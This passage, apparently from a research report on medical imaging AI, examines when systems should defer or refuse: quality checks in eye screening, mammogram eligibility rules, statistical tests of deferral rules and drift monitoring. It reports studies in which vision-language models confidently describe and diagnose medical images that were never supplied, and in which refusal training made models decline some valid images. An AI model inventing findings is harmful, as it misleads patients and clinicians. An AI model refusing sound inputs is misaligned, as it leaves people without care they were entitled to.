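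Some papers merge the two targets, unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs, in their definitions. Woodland and colleagues call a liver scan out-of-distribution if the program's outline overlaps the correct one by less than 95% on a standard measure, wherever the scan came from. Their detection AUROC therefore measures failure detection and is not comparable with the figures from *OpenMIBOOD*. RF-Deep is a special case where the two targets nearly coincide, because any lung tumour that the program outlines in a patient without lung cancer is an error.

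### Right answers that nobody has tested

A good reply to the two-by-two count is that the example simply assumes the 90 answers on the new scanner are correct. In a clinic, nobody knows the error rate on a new kind of image until somebody has checked it. It could be 10% or 60%. A model tested only on adults has no established accuracy on children, even if it reads the first child's radiograph correctly. On this view, deferral is right because the evidence for the model's accuracy does not cover the image.

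Anthony and Kamnitsas provide some support for this view. They covered the ruler or annotation in each of 478 images by hand, using a patch from the same image, and ran the classifiers again. Some answers had been correct only when the ruler or annotation was visible. On unfamiliar images, these answers made up a larger share of those remaining after a softmax threshold removed the less confident answers. A failure-detection score counts them as successes, but they could become wrong at another clinic that used rulers on different kinds of lesion.

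This reply justifies deferral only until someone has tested the model on the new images. After that, deferral should depend on the measured error rate. Every image differs a little from the training data, and the reply doesn't establish how large the difference must be to justify deferral. It also doesn't address the 54 errors on familiar images, which were most of the errors in the example.

Anthony and Kamnitsas conclude that a system should use both triggers. They first removed images far from the training data, then those with low softmax confidence. The remaining answers were more accurate, and fewer of them depended on a ruler or annotation. But the combination also removed more images than either trigger alone, and they did not compare the three methods at an equal number of removals, so part of the gain may come from removing more images.

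## Refusing poor or ineligible images: eye clinics in Thailand and breast screening in Scotland

Removing more images makes the remaining answers more accurate, but someone else then has to assess the patients whose images were removed. Where radiologists already read every exam, as in Utrecht and Aberdeen, this adds little work. In the Thai clinics where Google tested an eye-screening AI, a patient whose photograph was refused could lose a day's work.

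The AI screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes if nobody catches it early. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients to screen and 200 retinal specialists, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in *MIT Technology Review*. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, whose answer could take ten weeks. The AI could in principle produce a result within ten minutes.

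Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, watched nurses use the system in 11 clinics and interviewed them. Google's developers had trained the AI on high-quality photographs and built in a check that refused any image below a set quality. The clinics often had poor lighting, and the nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour. The check refused more than a fifth of the images.

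At first, a refusal meant an automatic referral. The nurse told the patient to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or paid leave. Nurses were frustrated, especially when they thought a refused photograph showed a healthy eye. Some spent time retaking pictures, and some tried to edit them. Editing is worrying because a brightened picture might pass the image-quality check without showing any more of the retina.

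The team then changed what happened after a refusal. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Beede writes that eye specialists began to review the refused images alongside the patient's records and referred only the patients who needed it. Fewer patients had to travel because of a refused image, and the quality check could stay as strict as before.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of the same system, which screened 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites in Thailand between December 2018 and March 2020. A specialist reviewed every image, including those the system refused. The AI found 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists, at about the same specificity. The trial referred 31.5% of patients, but that figure combines referrals for eye disease,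 poor vision and ungradable images, and excludes anyone whose eyes the staff could not photograph at all.

### Where to set the quality threshold

A quality check of this kind is a second model, which gives each image a score for how readable it is. The system refuses images that score below a threshold. Raising the threshold nearly always improves accuracy on the accepted images, but each step costs more refusals than the last. Suppose a clinic takes 1,000 photographs:

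| Photographs | Number | Errors if the AI reads them | Refusals per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly blurred | 60 | 24 | 2.5 |
| Dark in places | 90 | 11 | 8 |
| Slightly soft | 150 | 9 | 17 |
| Sharp | 700 | 21 | 33 |

Refusing only the badly blurred photographs lowers the error rate among the rest from 6.5% to 4.4%. Refusing the dark ones too lowers it to 3.5%. Refusing the soft ones as well lowers it to 3.0%, but this last step means refusing 150 more photographs. A developer who reports accuracy only on accepted images has a strong incentive to refuse them, because doing so improves the reported accuracy and the burden falls on the patients and the clinic.

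*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers of Google's system set its quality threshold to favour the accuracy of the disease model, and that a hospital could in principle choose a different threshold. By then the system had screened more than 600,000 patients in the state of Tamil Nadu. Ophthalmologists graded one photograph from each of 4,537 of these patients. The AI had refused 947 of the photographs (20.9%), while the ophthalmologists found 596 (13.1%) ungradable.

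So at least 351 of the AI's refusals were photographs that a specialist could read. The AI also refused more photographs than the 674 in which it found moderate or worse retinopathy. The clinics had tried to prevent refusals by taking up to three photographs per eye and, if all of them failed, using drops to widen the pupil. It is unclear whether the 20.9% includes first attempts that staff later replaced.

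Some of these refusals helped. The ophthalmologists found 146 severe cases. The AI graded four of them as only moderate, and its reported sensitivity was 97.0% on the photographs it accepted, which implies that it accepted photographs of about 133 cases and refused those of the other dozen or so. Those patients still reached an eye doctor, because the clinics referred everyone with an ungradable eye.

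But that is roughly one severe case for every 30 refused photographs that a specialist could read. A specialist reviewing them remotely, as in the revised Thai protocol, could have found the same dozen cases and spared most of the other patients a trip. One busy specialist would probably do a little worse than the study's graders, because three graders assessed each photograph and the study kept only photographs on which they reached a consensus.

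Another remedy is to make the disease model better at reading poor photographs, so that fewer need to be refused. Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* draws this lesson from the project and advises developers to train on data whose quality reflects real conditions. None of these studies reports how the disease model would have performed on the photographs that the check refused, so the number of errors the refusals prevented is unknown.

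### Older patients and cloudy eyes

In India, the AI refused 32.5% of photographs from patients over 60 and 14.9% of those from younger patients. The difference between men (22.2%) and women (19.5%) was much smaller.

The ophthalmologists also found more ungradable photographs among older patients and men, so the AI's check does not explain the whole difference. Brant and colleagues suggest that older people more often have clouding inside the eye and pupils that don't open fully. They could not confirm this, because the clinics did not photograph the front of the eye.

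What should happen next depends on why the photograph is poor. If a cataract has blurred it, the patient may need an eye doctor anyway, so a referral is useful. If the room was too bright for the pupil to open, a second photograph in a darker room would be enough. A quality score does not distinguish between these causes. A clinic that raises its quality threshold to gain a little accuracy will probably send away older patients first, even if it never considers age.

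### Checking a mammogram before the AI reads it

Mammography programs can check the number of views as well as image sharpness. A standard screening exam has four images, two of each breast, taken from above and from an oblique angle. A program can count them from the image headers and refuse an exam with a missing or extra view. This takes little computation and needs no AI.

Positioning is harder to check. In the oblique view, the chest muscle appears as a wedge in the upper corner. A common check is to draw a line from the nipple at right angles to the edge of the muscle. If the line meets the muscle, the image probably includes enough of the breast. If it reaches the back edge of the image first, tissue may be missing.

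Let a and b be the two ends of the visible muscle edge and n the nipple. The line meets the muscle edge, or its extension, at a fraction

t = (n − a)·(b − a) / |b − a|²

of the way from a to b, and the image passes if t is between 0 and 1. Suppose the edge runs from (60, 0) to (0, 150), in millimetres from the upper back corner of the image. With the nipple at (100, 110), t is 0.54 and the image passes. With the nipple at (100, 200), t is 1.06, and the lines would meet about 3 mm outside the image, so it fails.

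In *Landmark Regression with Attention U-Net for Assessing Breast Positioning Quality*, Denizoglu, Tanyel and colleagues (2026) trained a network to find these points in 2,000 oblique images from 1,000 exams. Its estimate of where the lines meet was off by 5.9 mm on average, more than the 3 mm that decided the second example. The network caught 80.2% of the images that failed the rule and wrongly failed 11.3% of those that passed.

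Even a network that applied the rule perfectly would refuse too many images, because the rule failed 747 and an experienced radiologist judged only 537 to be poorly positioned. Since each exam has two oblique images, a system that required both to pass would refuse between 374 and 747 of the 1,000 exams. The study did not test whether a cancer-detecting AI does worse on those exams. The check makes more sense as an alert to the radiographer right after the exposure, as Denizoglu and colleagues propose, when a repeat takes minutes and the woman doesn't have to come back.

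### Markers, implants and pacemakers

Even a sharp, well-positioned mammogram can contain something that misleads an AI. *Radio-opaque artefacts in digital mammography* (Schueppert, Glocker and Roschewitz, 2024) examines objects that block X-rays, such as implants, pacemakers and the small markers that staff stick to the skin. A round marker shows where a mole is, and a triangular one shows where somebody has felt a lump.

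They labelled 22,012 images by hand and trained a detector, which reached an average AUC of 0.993. It found at least one such object in about 22% of the full collection of 398,458 mammograms. They trained a separate network to distinguish normal mammograms from those with any finding, benign or malignant.

| Images | Share of the collection | AUC of the screening network |
|---|---|---|
| No artefact | 78% | 0.86 |
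| Round marker | 9.7% | 0.86 |
| Triangular marker | 2.8% | 0.79 |
| Implant | 2.8% | 0.72 |
| Pacemaker or other device | 0.3% | 0.83 |

(The rest of the 22% are mostly images taken with a small compression plate to examine a suspicious area more closely, which the team left out of the screening test.)

If every image with an artefact were refused, most of the refusals would be unnecessary, because round markers were the most common object and did not measurably worsen the network's performance. Refusing only images with triangular markers, implants or devices would remove at most 5.9% of the images, including all the groups in which the network did worse.

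The triangular markers also show how an object can mislead a network that has learned from it. In this collection, about two-thirds of the images with a triangle had a finding, compared with a quarter of all images. At a threshold chosen for the whole test set, the network tended to classify images with triangles as positive, even when they were normal. A triangle is good evidence of a finding because it marks where somebody felt a lump, but the radiologist already knows about the lump and wants to know what the X-ray adds.

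Implants and devices also raised the scores, and specificity fell. As with the Aberdeen update, a confidence trigger could miss false positives that scored far above the threshold, though Schueppert and colleagues did not test one. A new threshold would not be enough for implants, because the AUC was only 0.72.

### The 1,260 exams that Mia did not read

The breast screening service in Aberdeen tried Mia, the AI from the earlier software-update study, on live exams in a trial that de Vries and colleagues call GEMINI. Mia accepted an exam only if it had exactly one of each of the four standard views and the header recorded the patient as female. It left 1,260 exams unread because they met its exclusion criteria.

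The results section gives this as 10.4%, and the discussion as 10.8%. The first figure is 1,260 out of 12,161 women. Between February and October 2023, 17,421 women attended. Of these, 93 opted out, the researchers excluded 175 whose images had to be repeated for technical reasons, and an IT fault kept the images of another 4,992 from reaching Mia, which left 12,161. A share of 10.8% would require a total of about 11,670, which matches none of the totals in the article's text.

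No woman lost the usual care through a refusal, because two people read every exam. The 1,260 women did miss an extra check. When Mia recommended a recall and the readers had not, two or three senior readers reviewed the exam. They did this for 1,345 exams and recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer.

The benefits therefore apply only to the women whose exams Mia read, as de Vries and colleagues point out. The 11 extra cancers detected amount to 1.0 per 1,000 among those 10,889 women, but 0.9 per 1,000 among all 12,161 women whose images reached Mia. In simulations, the main strategy cut the number of human reads by up to 31%. If the refused exams still need two readers and take an average number of reads, the saving across both groups is about 28%, so a service that planned its staffing around 31% would have too few readers.

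It would help to know whether the 1,260 women whom Mia excluded differed from the others, but the researchers report no such comparison. The eligibility rule is much more likely than the IT fault to select an unusual group. The researchers did compare the women affected by the fault with the others and found almost the same cancer rate (10.2 and 10.3 per 1,000), a similar recall rate and the same median age. That was reassuring but not very surprising, because the fault came from a computer session that timed out after 30 minutes without activity.

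For example, a woman who has had a breast removed cannot supply four views, and she may have had cancer before. A woman whose breast doesn't fit in one exposure will have too many images. Women who find it hard to hold the position may have too few or too many. The article does not give the number of women excluded for each reason. Implants alone did not disqualify anyone, since Mia read the exams of 64 women who had them.

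The service had paused changes to its mammography machines during the trial, but earlier changes remained in place. Kheiron recommended recalibrating Mia first, but time and governance constraints ruled that out, so the team used thresholds from the older exams. Mia then recalled 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier study. De Vries and colleagues suggest that natural variation or an intervening software change caused the increase.

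The machines in the trial ran software version 1.10, but the earlier Aberdeen paper names only versions 1.7 and 1.8. A system that accepted only the versions named in that paper would have refused every exam.

### Models that answer without an image

Mia rejected exams that did not fit its rules, but many vision-language models have no such rules and will answer questions about a missing image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked several of these models 200 questions, such as what type of fracture a chest X-ray showed, with no X-ray attached. The models included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all of which now have successors.

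On average, the models described the missing image more than 60% of the time. Asadi and colleagues counted only answers that expressed no doubt and did not mention that the image was missing. With extra instructions of a kind common in AI evaluations, most models described the missing image 90% to 100% of the time. Newer versions were not always better than older ones.

The invented findings tended towards serious disease. The team asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. "Normal" and no diagnosis were both frequent answers, but diseases together were more common, including melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If a photograph of a harmless mole failed to upload, the patient could receive a confident report of skin cancer.

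Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this failure. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it beat the leading image-reading models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model could evidently infer many of the answers from the questions alone.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to training. A model that ignores the image incurs a penalty equal to I(A; V | Q), the information that the image V adds about the answer A, given the question Q. This penalty can be small. If 95% of the answers to "Is there a collapsed lung?" are no, the image can add at most 0.29 bits per question. The training data also contain no examples with missing or mismatched images, so nothing teaches the model to decline.

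They tested ten models on questions from ten fields, including chest radiographs and pathology. Each question came once with the right image and three times with an invalid one, which was blank, from another field, or a different image from the same field. Before further training, the models gave unsupported answers to 45% to 88% of the invalid inputs. The team then trained them on examples of all three kinds, with a refusal as the correct response. The range fell to between 3% and 18%, and the models no longer gave unsupported answers to blank images.

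The drawback was that some valid images were refused too. When the team trained one model four times, changing only the random starting point, it refused between 3.5% and 25% of valid images. A hospital would therefore have to measure this rate on the exact version it planned to use.

Most of the remaining errors involved the wrong image of the right kind, such as another patient's chest radiograph. People also find these hard. Two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 such cases, but on only 13 of 140 blank ones. Ordinary hospital software is better suited than the model to catching a missing image or another patient's radiograph. It can count the attached images before sending the question and compare the patient number in the header with the one in the request.

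A wrong body part or scan type is harder to detect, because headers often mislabel these. Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) tested in *MedObvious* whether vision-language models could do the checking. They showed 17 models small grids of medical images and asked whether one didn't belong, for example because it was upside down or showed a different part of the body. The best model averaged 63.2%, compared with 88.4% for a human expert.

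False alarms were the larger obstacle to using such a model to reject faulty images. In 705 of the 1,880 tasks, nothing was wrong. The human expert recognized this 95.7% of the time, GPT-4o 22.7% and Qwen3-VL-8B 2.9%, so Qwen3-VL-8B would have rejected nearly every sound set of images. The 17 models were mostly small or already old, and newer ones may do better.

The form of the question also affected the score. MedGemma, a small medical model from Google, scored 86.1% when it had to state the position of the odd image and 23.6% when it had to pick the position from a list. A hospital that used MedGemma to decide which inputs to refuse could change the number of refusals by rewording the prompt.

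## How to test a rule for abstaining

Small choices, such as the wording of a prompt, can change how many cases a system defers, so a hospital comparing deferral rules should fix as many of those choices as it can before it sees any results. It should decide which errors count and how many deferrals its clinicians can handle. It should then hold out all the data from some scanners, software versions and sites, set every threshold on the remaining data, and compare the rules on the held-out data at the same number of deferrals. The best rule should run for a while during routine care without clinicians seeing its output, and after launch someone should keep reviewing a sample of the cases it accepts.

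### Which errors count, and how many deferrals

A test of an abstention rule should count the errors that the rule lets through without warning, not the unfamiliar images it detects. In *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024), programs that outline organs and tumours handled some scans from unfamiliar sources well and failed on some from the familiar source.

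Traub and colleagues' AUGRC averages generalized risk, the share of silent errors, over every threshold. A hospital with one fixed threshold can use generalized risk directly and can give each error its own weight. Selective risk can make a very cautious rule look good. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a medical classifier that abstains on every image from a new scanner, and so has excellent accuracy on the images it accepts but poor coverage. When two rules defer the same number of cases, selective risk and generalized risk rank them identically.

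The clinic's staffing should determine the number of deferrals, and a yearly total is not enough to plan with. On a machine as busy as those in Aberdeen, a confidence trigger that defers 10% of exams sends back about 31 a month. A rule based on the software version sends back none until an update, then all 310 a month until somebody resets the threshold. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) reports deferral rates separately for familiar and unfamiliar images, which is useful because an overall rate of 10% can mean a tenth of every machine's exams or all the exams from one machine in ten.

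### Holding out scanners, versions and sites

A random split of exams, as in the Utrecht study, puts every scanner in both halves, so it tests a rule only on scanners whose images were used to develop it. Splitting by patient keeps each patient's images in one half, but the same scanner can still appear in both. Chapagai and colleagues fitted their combined error detectors on 3,080 NIH patients, then tested them on another 3,081 NIH patients and at the outside hospitals. Without the outside test, they would not have found that heat maps made the detector worse in Hanoi.

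The usual way to test a rule across scanners is to leave one out at a time. The team uses all the other scanners to set the operating point, the confidence threshold and the reference images for any distance measure, applies them unchanged to the one left out, and repeats this for each scanner. Anything else fitted to data, including quality checks and cropping programs, must also be fitted without the left-out scanner. The cropping bug in the liver audit barely showed in a pooled test because the classifier had seen some of the faulty exams from every scanner. A hospital that buys a finished product can't retrain the model, but it can still choose the thresholds this way. Software versions arrive in order, so the fairest test for them sets the thresholds on older versions and checks them on the next one.

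A provenance rule defers every exam from a held-out scanner by construction, so there is no point in testing whether it does. Running the model on those exams does show whether deferral was needed. If the model errs on 2% of exams from known scanners and about 2% from each held-out scanner, the rule mostly defers exams the model would have read correctly. If the error rate rises to 12% on one held-out scanner, there is a case for the rule.

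Testing a rule on a few scanners gives only weak assurance. If the next scanner is a random draw from the same pool as those tested, then after a test on three scanners, the rule has a one in four chance of doing worse on the next than on any of them. After 19, the chance is one in 20. A scanner from a new maker isn't a random draw from that pool, so the real risk may well be higher. For the same reason, the worst result across held-out scanners is more useful to a hospital than the average.

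### Two rules and 10,000 exams

Suppose a clinic has 10,000 exams, and its radiologists can review 1,000 of them. Known software produced 9,000 exams, and the model is wrong on 2% of these, or 180. A new version of the software produced the other 1,000, and the model is wrong on 12% of these, or 120. A provenance rule defers all 1,000 exams from the new version, so it catches 120 errors. A confidence rule that also defers 1,000 exams picks 900 from the known software and 100 from the new version. It catches half of the errors on exams from the known software (90) but only a fifth of those on exams from the new version (24), for a total of 114, because the update causes the model to assign high confidence to many wrong answers.

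| Rule | Deferred | Sound exams among them | Errors caught | Silent errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deferral | 1,000 | 970 | 30 | 270 |
| Provenance | 1,000 | 880 | 120 | 180 |
| Confidence | 1,000 | 886 | 114 | 186 |
| Both | 1,900 | 1,690 | 210 | 90 |

The two single rules leave nearly the same number of errors, but on different exams. All 180 errors under the provenance rule are on exams from known software, at the 2% rate the clinic had already accepted. The confidence rule leaves 90 errors on exams from known software and 96 among the 900 exams it accepts from updated machines, an error rate of 10.7%. The totals don't show that a woman whose exam came from an updated machine would be much worse off under the confidence rule.

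The difference of six errors is also too small to show that either rule is better. On new exams, both rules catch the same 24 errors, the provenance rule alone catches another 96, and the confidence rule alone catches another 90. If the rules were equally good, the 186 errors caught by only one rule would still split at least this unevenly more than half the time. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage* checks for this kind of fragility by redrawing the validation cases at random 1,000 times, choosing the best trigger each time, and counting how often the choice stays the same. The choice was unstable in two settings, where every candidate was weak at detecting errors and the best beat the second best by less than 0.01 in AUROC.

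The ranking can also depend on how serious each error is. Suppose the 180 silent errors under the provenance rule are 10 missed cancers and 170 needless recalls, and the 186 under the confidence rule are nine missed cancers and 177 needless recalls. The provenance rule does slightly better if all errors count equally. But if a missed cancer counts as much as 20 needless recalls, the confidence rule does better, with a weighted total of 357 compared with 370 for the provenance rule.

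### More new exams, or worse ones

The results of the example vary considerably with the share of exams from new software and the error rate on those exams. In every row of the next table, the confidence rule defers as many exams as the provenance rule. The first three rows assume, as before, that the confidence rule catches half of the errors on known software and a fifth of those on new software. In the last two rows, the number of deferrals changes, so the figures assume that the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, fitted to the original example.

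| New exams | Error rate on them | All errors | Left by provenance | Left by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 230 | 180 | 130 |
| 1,000 | 12% | 300 | 180 | 186 |
| 1,000 | 30% | 480 | 180 | 330 |
| 200 | 12% | 220 | 196 | about 178 |
| 3,000 | 12% | 500 | 140 | about 220 |

With 1,000 new exams, the break-even error rate e solves 1,000e = 90 + 200e, which gives 11.25%. Above this rate, deferring every new exam is better. If the scores stayed informative after the update and the confidence rule also caught half of the new errors, the break-even rate would rise to 18%. The decision therefore depends about as much on how informative the confidence scores remain as on the model's error rate.

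The confidence rule does better when there are only 200 new exams, because the 200 least certain exams of 10,000 contain a lot of errors. When it defers 3,000, many of them are exams that the model was fairly sure of and got right.

A ranking of rules from one benchmark therefore may not hold in a given clinic. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) found, using photographs, that the relative performance of methods changed with the proportion of unfamiliar images, the penalty for accepting them and where they came from. Methods that became better at finding unfamiliar images often became worse at the whole task, which also includes catching errors on familiar ones.

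### Whether combining the triggers helps

In the example, using both triggers leaves 90 errors but takes 1,900 deferrals. A fair comparison allows the confidence rule 1,900 deferrals too, which would leave about 141 errors under the bell-curve assumption. The combination is therefore better here, but by about 50 errors rather than the 96 that the first table suggests. Anthony and Kamnitsas recommended a combination based on similar evidence, without matching the number of removals.

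It also helps when the clinic can defer at most 1,000 exams. Under the same assumption, the best plan defers every exam whose chance of error, given its software version and confidence score, is above about 9%. It defers about 660 new exams and 340 known ones, and leaves about 148 errors, compared with 180 and 186 for the single rules. In practice, the clinic would set a separate confidence threshold for each software version, with a much stricter one for the new version.

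Someone has to measure the error rate on the new version with labelled exams, so the clinic has to defer every new exam until it has them.

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, worked out the best combination for a more general problem. Some of the incoming images are unfamiliar, the system must accept at least a share t of the familiar ones, and accepting an unfamiliar image has a cost whether or not the answer is right. They proved that the best rule adds two numbers and defers if the total is too high:

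s(x) = r(x) + c·g(x), with c = αt/(1 − α).

Here r(x) is the model's expected error on an image if it is familiar. g(x) is how likely the image is among unfamiliar images divided by how likely it is among familiar ones, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the relative weight of accepting unfamiliar images.

If α is 0.1 and t is 0.9, c is 0.1. Suppose the cut-off is 0.28. An odd-looking image on which the model seems reliable, with r = 0.02 and g = 3, scores 0.32, so the system defers it to a clinician. An ordinary image that the model finds difficult, with r = 0.25 and g = 0.2, scores 0.27 and is not deferred. An image that is somewhat odd and somewhat difficult, with r = 0.15 and g = 1.5, scores 0.30 and is deferred. A system that deferred any image with r above 0.20 or g above 2 would have deferred the difficult image but not the last one.

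The ratio g is hard to estimate. Franc and colleagues also proved that, without assumptions about the data, no method can reliably learn the best rule from familiar images alone, however many it has. This is a theoretical argument for holding out scanners during development, since a team that has images only from known scanners has no data for estimating g. The method Franc and colleagues propose needs no labels for the unfamiliar images. It learns from a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images, which a hospital could collect by recording those that reach the model in daily use. They tested it on photographs, so its value for scanner changes is unproven.

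The added penalty for unfamiliar images also assumes that a model should be penalized for answering on kinds of images it hasn't been tested on, even when its answer is right, which is disputed. A hospital that objects only to wrong answers can set α to zero, but it then needs an estimate of r that remains correct on new scanners. The Stanford radiographs show how badly such an estimate can fail.

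### How many cases are enough

If a reviewer checks m accepted cases and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be above zero. The highest rate p still plausible at 95% confidence solves (1 − p)^m = 0.05, which is close to 3/m. This limit is about 0.5% with 600 cases and 1% with 300. One error among the 600 raises it to about 0.8%, and two raise it to just over 1%.

This assumes that the team chose the rule beforehand. A team that tries many rules and keeps the best needs a stricter test. Gogulapati had 315 combinations of confidence score, threshold and sample size, so he divided the permitted 5% risk of a false assurance by 315 and tested each combination at that level. At that level, 600 cases without an error support an error limit of only about 1.4%, and a limit of 0.5% takes about 1,750 such cases. A hospital that fixes one rule in advance can test it with far fewer cases.

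The same correction hurts weak scores when labels are scarce. Gogulapati aimed for an error rate below 5% among accepted photographs. With 1,000 labelled photographs, the threshold on entropy passed, and the model decided 84.8% of the test photographs and got 2.05% of those wrong. A score combining entropy, maximum softmax and feature distance also passed, but the model decided only 80.6%. With 250 labelled photographs, neither the combined score nor distance alone could pass at any threshold. To pass, a threshold had to accept at least 171 photographs with no errors, or more if there were any errors.

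Missed cancers are harder to test for because the sample has to consist of cancers. To show that the system silently misses fewer than 1% of them, a study needs about 300 cancers with none missed. At one cancer per 100 exams, this takes about 30,000 exams. If the system misses one cancer, the study needs about 470 cancers, and if it misses two, about 630.

Each software version needs its own 300 cancers, because the test is meant to show whether the version matters. At Aberdeen's detection rate of 0.8%, collecting them would take 37,500 exams, or two years of work for all five machines. Some Hologic versions stay in use for only a year or two, so the test could finish after the next update. Even a good system would probably fail. If it silently misses one cancer in 200, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of missing none of the 300.

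No clinic will do this for every update, and the realistic alternatives all provide weaker evidence. A clinic can accept a looser limit, since zero misses in 100 cancers puts an upper limit of about 3% on the miss rate. It can pool its data with other services that use the same version and the same image-processing settings. Or it can test whether the update changed the scores, which requires no cancer cases, and rely on the earlier evidence if they didn't change.

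The calculations also treat exams as independent draws from the population that the system will later be used on, so four views of the same woman count as one case. None of these limits carries over to a machine whose exams were not in the sample. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes the same restriction for conformal prediction, a popular way of attaching guarantees to a model's outputs. Those guarantees hold for any distribution of data, but only while that distribution stays the same.

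### Running the rule silently

In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the system processes live exams but nobody in the clinic sees its output. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an AI in the English health service that started this way. Radiologists and other clinicians couldn't see its results, which the team reviewed afterwards and used to configure the system. Silent trials suit deferral rules particularly well because the software can record what several rules would have done with the same exam. Live exams also include images from newly installed equipment, which stored images predate.

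*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* lists what to measure at this stage, including sensitivity, calibration, results for subgroups and how often alerts would occur. For a deferral rule, the equivalent of alert frequency is the number of exams it would send back per machine per day. This can be measured quickly, and in London two weeks were enough to show that the operating point of Google's system was wrong.

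Rare errors take far longer to measure. Three months on five machines as busy as Aberdeen's would yield about 4,650 exams and 37 cancers. Even if the system silently missed none of those cancers, the true rate of silent misses could be as high as 8%. Some cancers that both the AI and the radiologists miss will only be found between screening rounds, so the team also has to follow the women up for a couple of years. Like the Utrecht study, the trial can't show how well radiologists would read if they saw only the deferred exams.

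There is no agreed way to run a silent trial. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, which found that terms and reporting varied widely and that healthcare had no formal guidance on silent evaluation. At the least, a hospital should write down in advance how long the trial will run and what result would stop the launch. Ideally, the trial would also continue until at least one machine has had an update, since a provenance rule is meant to handle updates.

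### Reading a sample of accepted cases

Once the system makes decisions on its own, the hospital stops learning about the cases the system accepts unless someone reviews some of them. The simplest way to choose those cases is at random. If the true error rate is 2%, a sample of 600 will contain about 12 errors, which gives an estimated rate between 1% and 3.5%.

A random sample is an inefficient way to find errors concentrated on one machine. Under the confidence rule in the example, the system accepts 8,100 exams from known software, with 90 errors, and 900 from new software, with 96. A random sample of 600 would include only about 60 exams from new software, with about six errors. If the reviewers read 300 from each group instead, they should find about three errors on known software and 32 on new, which would make the difference obvious.

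The overall error rate must then weight each group by its real share of exams, which gives 0.9 × 1.1% + 0.1 × 10.7%, or about 2.1%. Adding up the errors without weighting gives 35 out of 600, or almost 6%, which is too high. Exams that score just inside the threshold should also be sampled more heavily for the same reason, but some of the sample must come from the most confident cases, because no trigger would send those back.

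The reviewers should read these exams mixed in with ordinary ones and without seeing the AI's answer, which might sway them. Even then, a second look is a poor test for missed cancers, though it catches needless recalls and gross failures. If the system misses one cancer per 1,000 accepted exams, a sample of 600 will probably contain no missed cancers, and a radiologist could also overlook any that it did contain. Finding missed cancers requires later diagnoses, which hospitals can get by linking the AI's records to a cancer registry.

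### Monitoring headers, features and scores

Sampling is slow, so it needs to run alongside checks that don't depend on a diagnosis. *RAISE* (Cardoso, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023) recommends checking each input's scan type, the body part listed in its header, its acquisition settings, and measures of noise and motion. For outputs, it suggests using uncertainty scores, agreement between models and limits on plausible values, and tracking the distribution of results. Many products lack these checks, so the paper proposes building them once into the platform that runs all of a hospital's AI products.

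Tests on scores and features compare a batch of recent exams with a reference batch. For scores, a common test is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the two batches' cumulative distributions. In the invented clinic used to illustrate the Aberdeen update, 75% of the old scores but only 45% of the new ones were at or below 0.18, a gap of 30 percentage points. With a large reference set and 50 new exams, a gap of more than about 19 points would be unlikely to arise by chance.

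For features, which are long lists of numbers, one option is maximum mean discrepancy. It measures the average similarity of images within each batch and between the two batches:

within the old + within the new − 2 × between.

If the batches come from the same source, the result is close to zero. To check whether a larger value could be due to chance, the program repeatedly shuffles the images between the batches and counts how often a random split gives a value at least that large.

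These tests also raise false alarms. A test at the usual 5% significance level, run weekly on an unchanged machine, will raise two or three false alarms a year. Across five machines, that is about one a month. A hospital can use a stricter level or wait for two alarms in a row, but either choice delays detection of a real change.

*Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the whole sequence for a single scanner. A software update arrives in week 6. The weekly difference between the AI's results and its baseline crosses the alarm threshold in week 7, and in week 8 the staff pause the AI, look for the cause and roll back the change. They fix errors in image preparation and test again, and the difference returns to normal by week 10. The AI ran on changed images for about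 a week before the alarm, whereas a version rule would have held those exams back from the start.

### Telling a change in the patients from a change in the images

An alarm doesn't show whether the patients or the images have changed, and aligning the scores is right only if the images have. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to tell the two apart without diagnoses for the new patients.

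The first step is to run both kinds of test, because each misses some cases. On 1,000 chest radiographs from a Spanish hospital, the two tests detected simulated changes at these rates.

| Test | More pneumonia (4% to 20%) | Fewer women (51% to 25%) | Different mix of two scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic model's scores | 100% | 5% | 75% |
| Features from a general image network | 65% | 100% | 100% |

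Together they detected almost every change. The general network, trained on unlabelled everyday photographs, detected changes in the images better than the diagnostic model's own features did. This fits the theory that a diagnostic model discards information it doesn't need.

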